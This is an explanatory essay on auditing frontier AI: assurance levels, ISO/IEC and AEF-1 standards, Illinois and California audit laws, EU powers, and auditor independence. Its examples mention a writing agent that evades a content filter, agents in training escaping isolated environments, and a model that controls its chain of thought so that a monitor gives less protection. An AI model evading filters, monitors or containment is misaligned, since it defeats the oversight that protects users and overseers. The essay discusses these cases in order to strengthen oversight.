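In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

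Some of the obstacles are technical. An auditor can't rule out hidden training runs without accounting for all of a company's computing power, which is hard to do. AAL-3 also requires cryptographic evidence of how the company trained its models, and researchers have publicly tested such proofs only on models far smaller than today's leading ones. AAL-4 requires hardware that can prove what it is running across entire data centres.

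Other obstacles are organisational. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit, and an oversight body has to receive the full report and be able to inspect the audit itself. No such body exists for frontier AI. Governments probably need to take part in AAL-4 audits, because auditors may need security clearances and legal authority. Brundage and colleagues envision using these audits to verify, for example, a safety agreement between the United States and China.

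The definitions are also preliminary, and giving a whole audit one level can hide differences in how closely the auditor examined each part. For example, an auditor might monitor a company's network continuously but know its management only from an organisation chart. Stating a level for each claim would be more informative.

### What a certificate covers

Many companies that want to show they manage AI responsibly will seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. The standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to handle AI. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, choose controls and justify those it leaves out, audit itself, and correct the faults it finds. An outside body can then certify the management system, usually for three years with yearly checks.

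ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is for the certifying bodies. It sets out what their auditors must know about AI and how they should work out the time an audit needs. National accreditation bodies can use it to check the certifying bodies.

If the company in the email example held a certificate, the certifier would have checked that someone had assessed the writing agent's risks, that a named manager was responsible for the filter, and that staff followed up complaints. It would not have had to test the agent on any blocked drafts. If a model update raised the agent's evasion rate from 1% to 9%, the company could keep its certificate as long as it followed its procedure for reviewing updates. The certificate may also cover only some products, so customers should check which ones before relying on it.

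The certificate is still useful, since many accidents come from poor requirements and handling errors, which a good management system can prevent.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, applies to those who test the models. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. Evaluators must disclose who they are, what they examined, how the company limited their access and what restrictions it placed on publication. They must also disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Their pay must not depend on the results, and they choose their own methods.

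| Standard | Applies to | What conformity would show about the writing agent | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company | Somebody assessed its risks and is responsible for them | How often the agent evades the filter |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certifier | Competent auditors checked the company's procedures | Whether those auditors ever saw the agent run |
| AEF-1 | The evaluator | Who tested the agent, with what access and restrictions | Whether the measured evasion rate is acceptable |

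None of the three standards sets a pass mark for a model's behaviour, so somebody else has to decide whether evading the filter in 1% of cases is tolerable for an agent that handles customers' data.

### Laws on audits

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315, which requires annual audits |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin |
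| 9 September 2026 | California enacts SB 813 and AB 1405 on who may audit |
| 18 September 2026 | California's governor brings forward deadlines under both laws |
| 18 November 2026 | California's expert group recommends compulsory independent testing |
| 1 May 2027 | Deadline for California's criteria for verification organisations |
| 1 December 2027 | Deadline for California's register of auditors |
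| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's audit duty begins |
| 1 January 2029 | Auditors in California need to register before they conduct covered audits |

#### Illinois: a duty to hire an auditor

SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, covers "large frontier developers". According to Mondaq's summary, these are companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028 they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent third party every year to audit whether they comply with the act. Similar laws in California and New York do not require such an audit.

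The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The first penalty would be at most 0.2% of the smallest covered developer's revenue, and no more than an AAL-2 audit might cost, so the publicity is probably a stronger incentive.

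The main weakness is that the developer writes the framework. An auditor can check a commitment to isolate agents from the internet during training, but if the developer commits only to having a committee review the isolation twice a year, the auditor may check only that the committee met. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, so a leaked account number would be far below the threshold.

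The act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Those standards can govern how an auditor gathers evidence, but they don't define what counts as an adequately isolated training environment. Brundage and colleagues say that there are not yet any agreed criteria for frontier AI that are detailed enough.

#### California: rules for auditors without a duty to hire one

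From 2029, California's AB 1405 will require anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" in the state to register. According to Mondaq's guide, such an audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A research group that tests a model's behaviour for other reasons would probably fall outside this definition.

Registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the past 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the matter under audit. They must keep reports and supporting documents for ten years, whereas the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for six months. According to the bill's official digest, published by CalMatters, auditors also may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit or retaliate against whistleblowers. The state can remove violators from the register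 and refer them to the attorney general.

SB 813 creates a second, voluntary tier of "independent verification organisations", which must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. If somebody sues a company over harm from its model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The meaning of that phrase is unclear, as Mondaq points out, but a court may count the audit in the company's favour.

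Companies can reuse earlier work for SB 813, including audits under ISO/IEC 42001, if a comparison shows that the requirements are substantially similar. This saves money, but the state will have to make sure that evidence about procedures does not replace tests of a model.

According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for AI systems and more demanding safety standards. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and made clear that no developer has to undergo an audit. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed both changes but still considered a state scheme for verification organisations premature.

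On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to carry them out sooner. The state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. It must also complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Newsom also asked experts whether the law should place auditors inside frontier AI companies.

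#### California's November recommendations

The four experts reported on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), their central proposals are that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards and that independent testing should be compulsory during training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that California should license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise.

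If legislators adopted these proposals, California would require audits, as Illinois does, but against standards that the audited company did not write. Testing during training would also let an auditor check the internet claim before the company releases the model. Neither news account mentions a requirement to place auditors on site, although Newsom had asked about one. The recommendations are not law, and legislators cannot introduce new bills until 7 December.

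*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends the more gradual approach of SB 53, California's existing law on frontier AI. The law relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the means to verify it. The report argues that this approach produces evidence for later rules and avoids premature ones, but that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

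#### The European Commission's powers

The AI Act gives the European Commission direct powers over providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough to judge compliance, test a model through its interface or by other technical means, including access to its source code. It can also test the most capable models for systemic risks, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Providers that break the rules or refuse access face the same maximum fine as companies that breach the Act's logging duties.

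These powers let a regulator inspect a company against its wishes, but they don't require yearly audits. The Commission may never test a given provider.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, partly fills this gap. Signatories commit to having independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for qualified evaluators and find none.

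### Voluntary promises

The United States has no federal law that requires such audits. A bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would require testing. For now the federal government relies on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

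Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. A promise to hire an external auditor also commits a company to little unless it sets a minimum level of access for the auditor. A company could keep such a promise with a three-week AAL-1 review of its best-behaved model. If the companies reported which assurance level their auditors reached, outsiders could at least compare the companies.

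Some developers have promised more. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow frontier development and committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that Newsom issued his order less than a week after Amodei's call.

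An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period, with nearly the same access as an employee. This would be much better than a yearly visit for checking the internet claim, because the evaluator could hear that engineers had loosened a filter to make a training run work and test the new filter the same day. METR now has such access at Anthropic, while OpenAI has so far given outsiders less.

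Embedding evaluators in a company resembles AAL-3 in duration, but AAL-3 also requires authority to examine any part of the company, funding from outside it, and an overseer who sees the full report. A company that embeds evaluators voluntarily can end the arrangement. Even in a good arrangement, evaluators who share an office with the staff for a year may find it harder to write a damning report about them.

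More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter about some of these problems. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. They also suggest that companies give several groups of evaluators the same access as their own safety staff, which would make it harder for a company to rely on the friendliest group.

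### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Usually the audited company chooses the auditor and signs the contract. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. At a California Senate hearing, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them.

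One remedy is to limit the share of an auditor's income that comes from any one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15%. Such a limit is hard to meet with so few frontier developers, because an auditor with six equally large clients gets about 17% of its income from each. Auditors could take on other work, but not consulting for the companies they audit.

Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund, which would then pay the evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. With a fund, companies would no longer pay evaluators directly, but the pressure that Saurous described also concerns access, since an evaluator paid by the fund would still need the company to invite it back.

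California's experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to evaluations. This seems the stronger remedy, because an auditor who embarrassed one company could still get the next assignment. It works only if the law also requires companies to admit the assigned auditor and sets a minimum level of access. The state would also need officials who can judge the quality of auditors.

The experts also propose funding a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees companies pay to auditors. The surcharge could work against their other aims, since it would add more to the cost of a thorough audit than to that of a cursory one. The effect would be smaller if the state decided how thorough each audit had to be.

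### Too few qualified people

An auditor of the internet claim needs to understand network security, reinforcement learning and how a large company makes decisions. Other claims need specialists in biology or mental health. In their policy guidelines, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues warn that most evaluations need a wide range of skills, and recommend that auditors also examine incentives inside the company.

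Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors with several tiers and separate endorsements for fields such as cybersecurity. A lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for parts of it. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let academic researchers contribute and learn. They also propose legal protection for auditors who test in good faith, because a small audit firm might otherwise refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit.

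Accreditation shows customers who is qualified, but it doesn't by itself train anyone and may at first reduce the number of people allowed to lead audits. The timetable is also tight, since Illinois's first audits begin eight months after California's deadline for publishing criteria for its verification organisations. Use of the exception in the European code could become common if auditors remain scarce.

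Strict independence rules shrink the pool further, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or own shares in them. Outside experts also join these companies. Of the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar now works for Anthropic and Dean Ball for OpenAI. This shows how closely the field's experts and companies are connected, though it is not evidence of bias in the report. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit, and would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company. That is a reasonable compromise while the field is small.

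### Box-ticking

O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues conclude that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. They also conclude that auditors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, worries more about voluntary tests that exist to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them.

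Both could be right, depending on what the law requires. If it requires a written policy on network isolation, companies will write one. They have less room to comply only on paper if an independent team must try to get out of the training environment and publish how far it got.

The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee financial auditors after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Its inspectors could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If the second auditor found a way out of the training environment in an afternoon and the first had reported none, the overseer would have good reason to question the first audit.

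Repeating audits is more informative than only measuring how often auditors agree, since two auditors who follow the same checklist can miss the same gap. But it roughly doubles the work on the selected audits and needs the same scarce specialists. The industry could also gain influence over the overseer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a significant share of the overseer's board should come from outside both AI companies and audit firms, and that several governments should appoint members.

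### Criteria that date quickly

Standards bodies often take years to revise a standard, while AI models change in months. A criterion written in March 2026 might reasonably have accepted, as a main safeguard, a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. A company using GPT-6 Astra in September could still have met that criterion, but the monitor would have given less protection because Astra has much more control over what it writes in its chain of thought.

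*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2024) argues that writing audit standards is not enough and can do harm, because many inconsistent standards appear and people ignore them. It proposes a permanent board to keep developing and updating audit standards and methods, drawing on examples from aviation, nuclear power and accounting.

A permanent board is better than a fixed list of tests, but it has to trade speed against legitimacy. The board may be almost as slow as an ordinary standards body if a government has to approve every change. If it can change the rules alone, companies have a reason to lobby it, and it could weaken a requirement as quickly as it could strengthen one.

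*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes keeping the goals stable and letting the practices change. A government could approve the goal that agents in training must not reach outside systems, and the board could decide each quarter which escape methods an auditor must try. A company's lobbyists could still weaken a test, but they could not remove the goal without a public decision. The board could also give each test an expiry date, so that outdated tests would lapse unless somebody made the case for keeping them.
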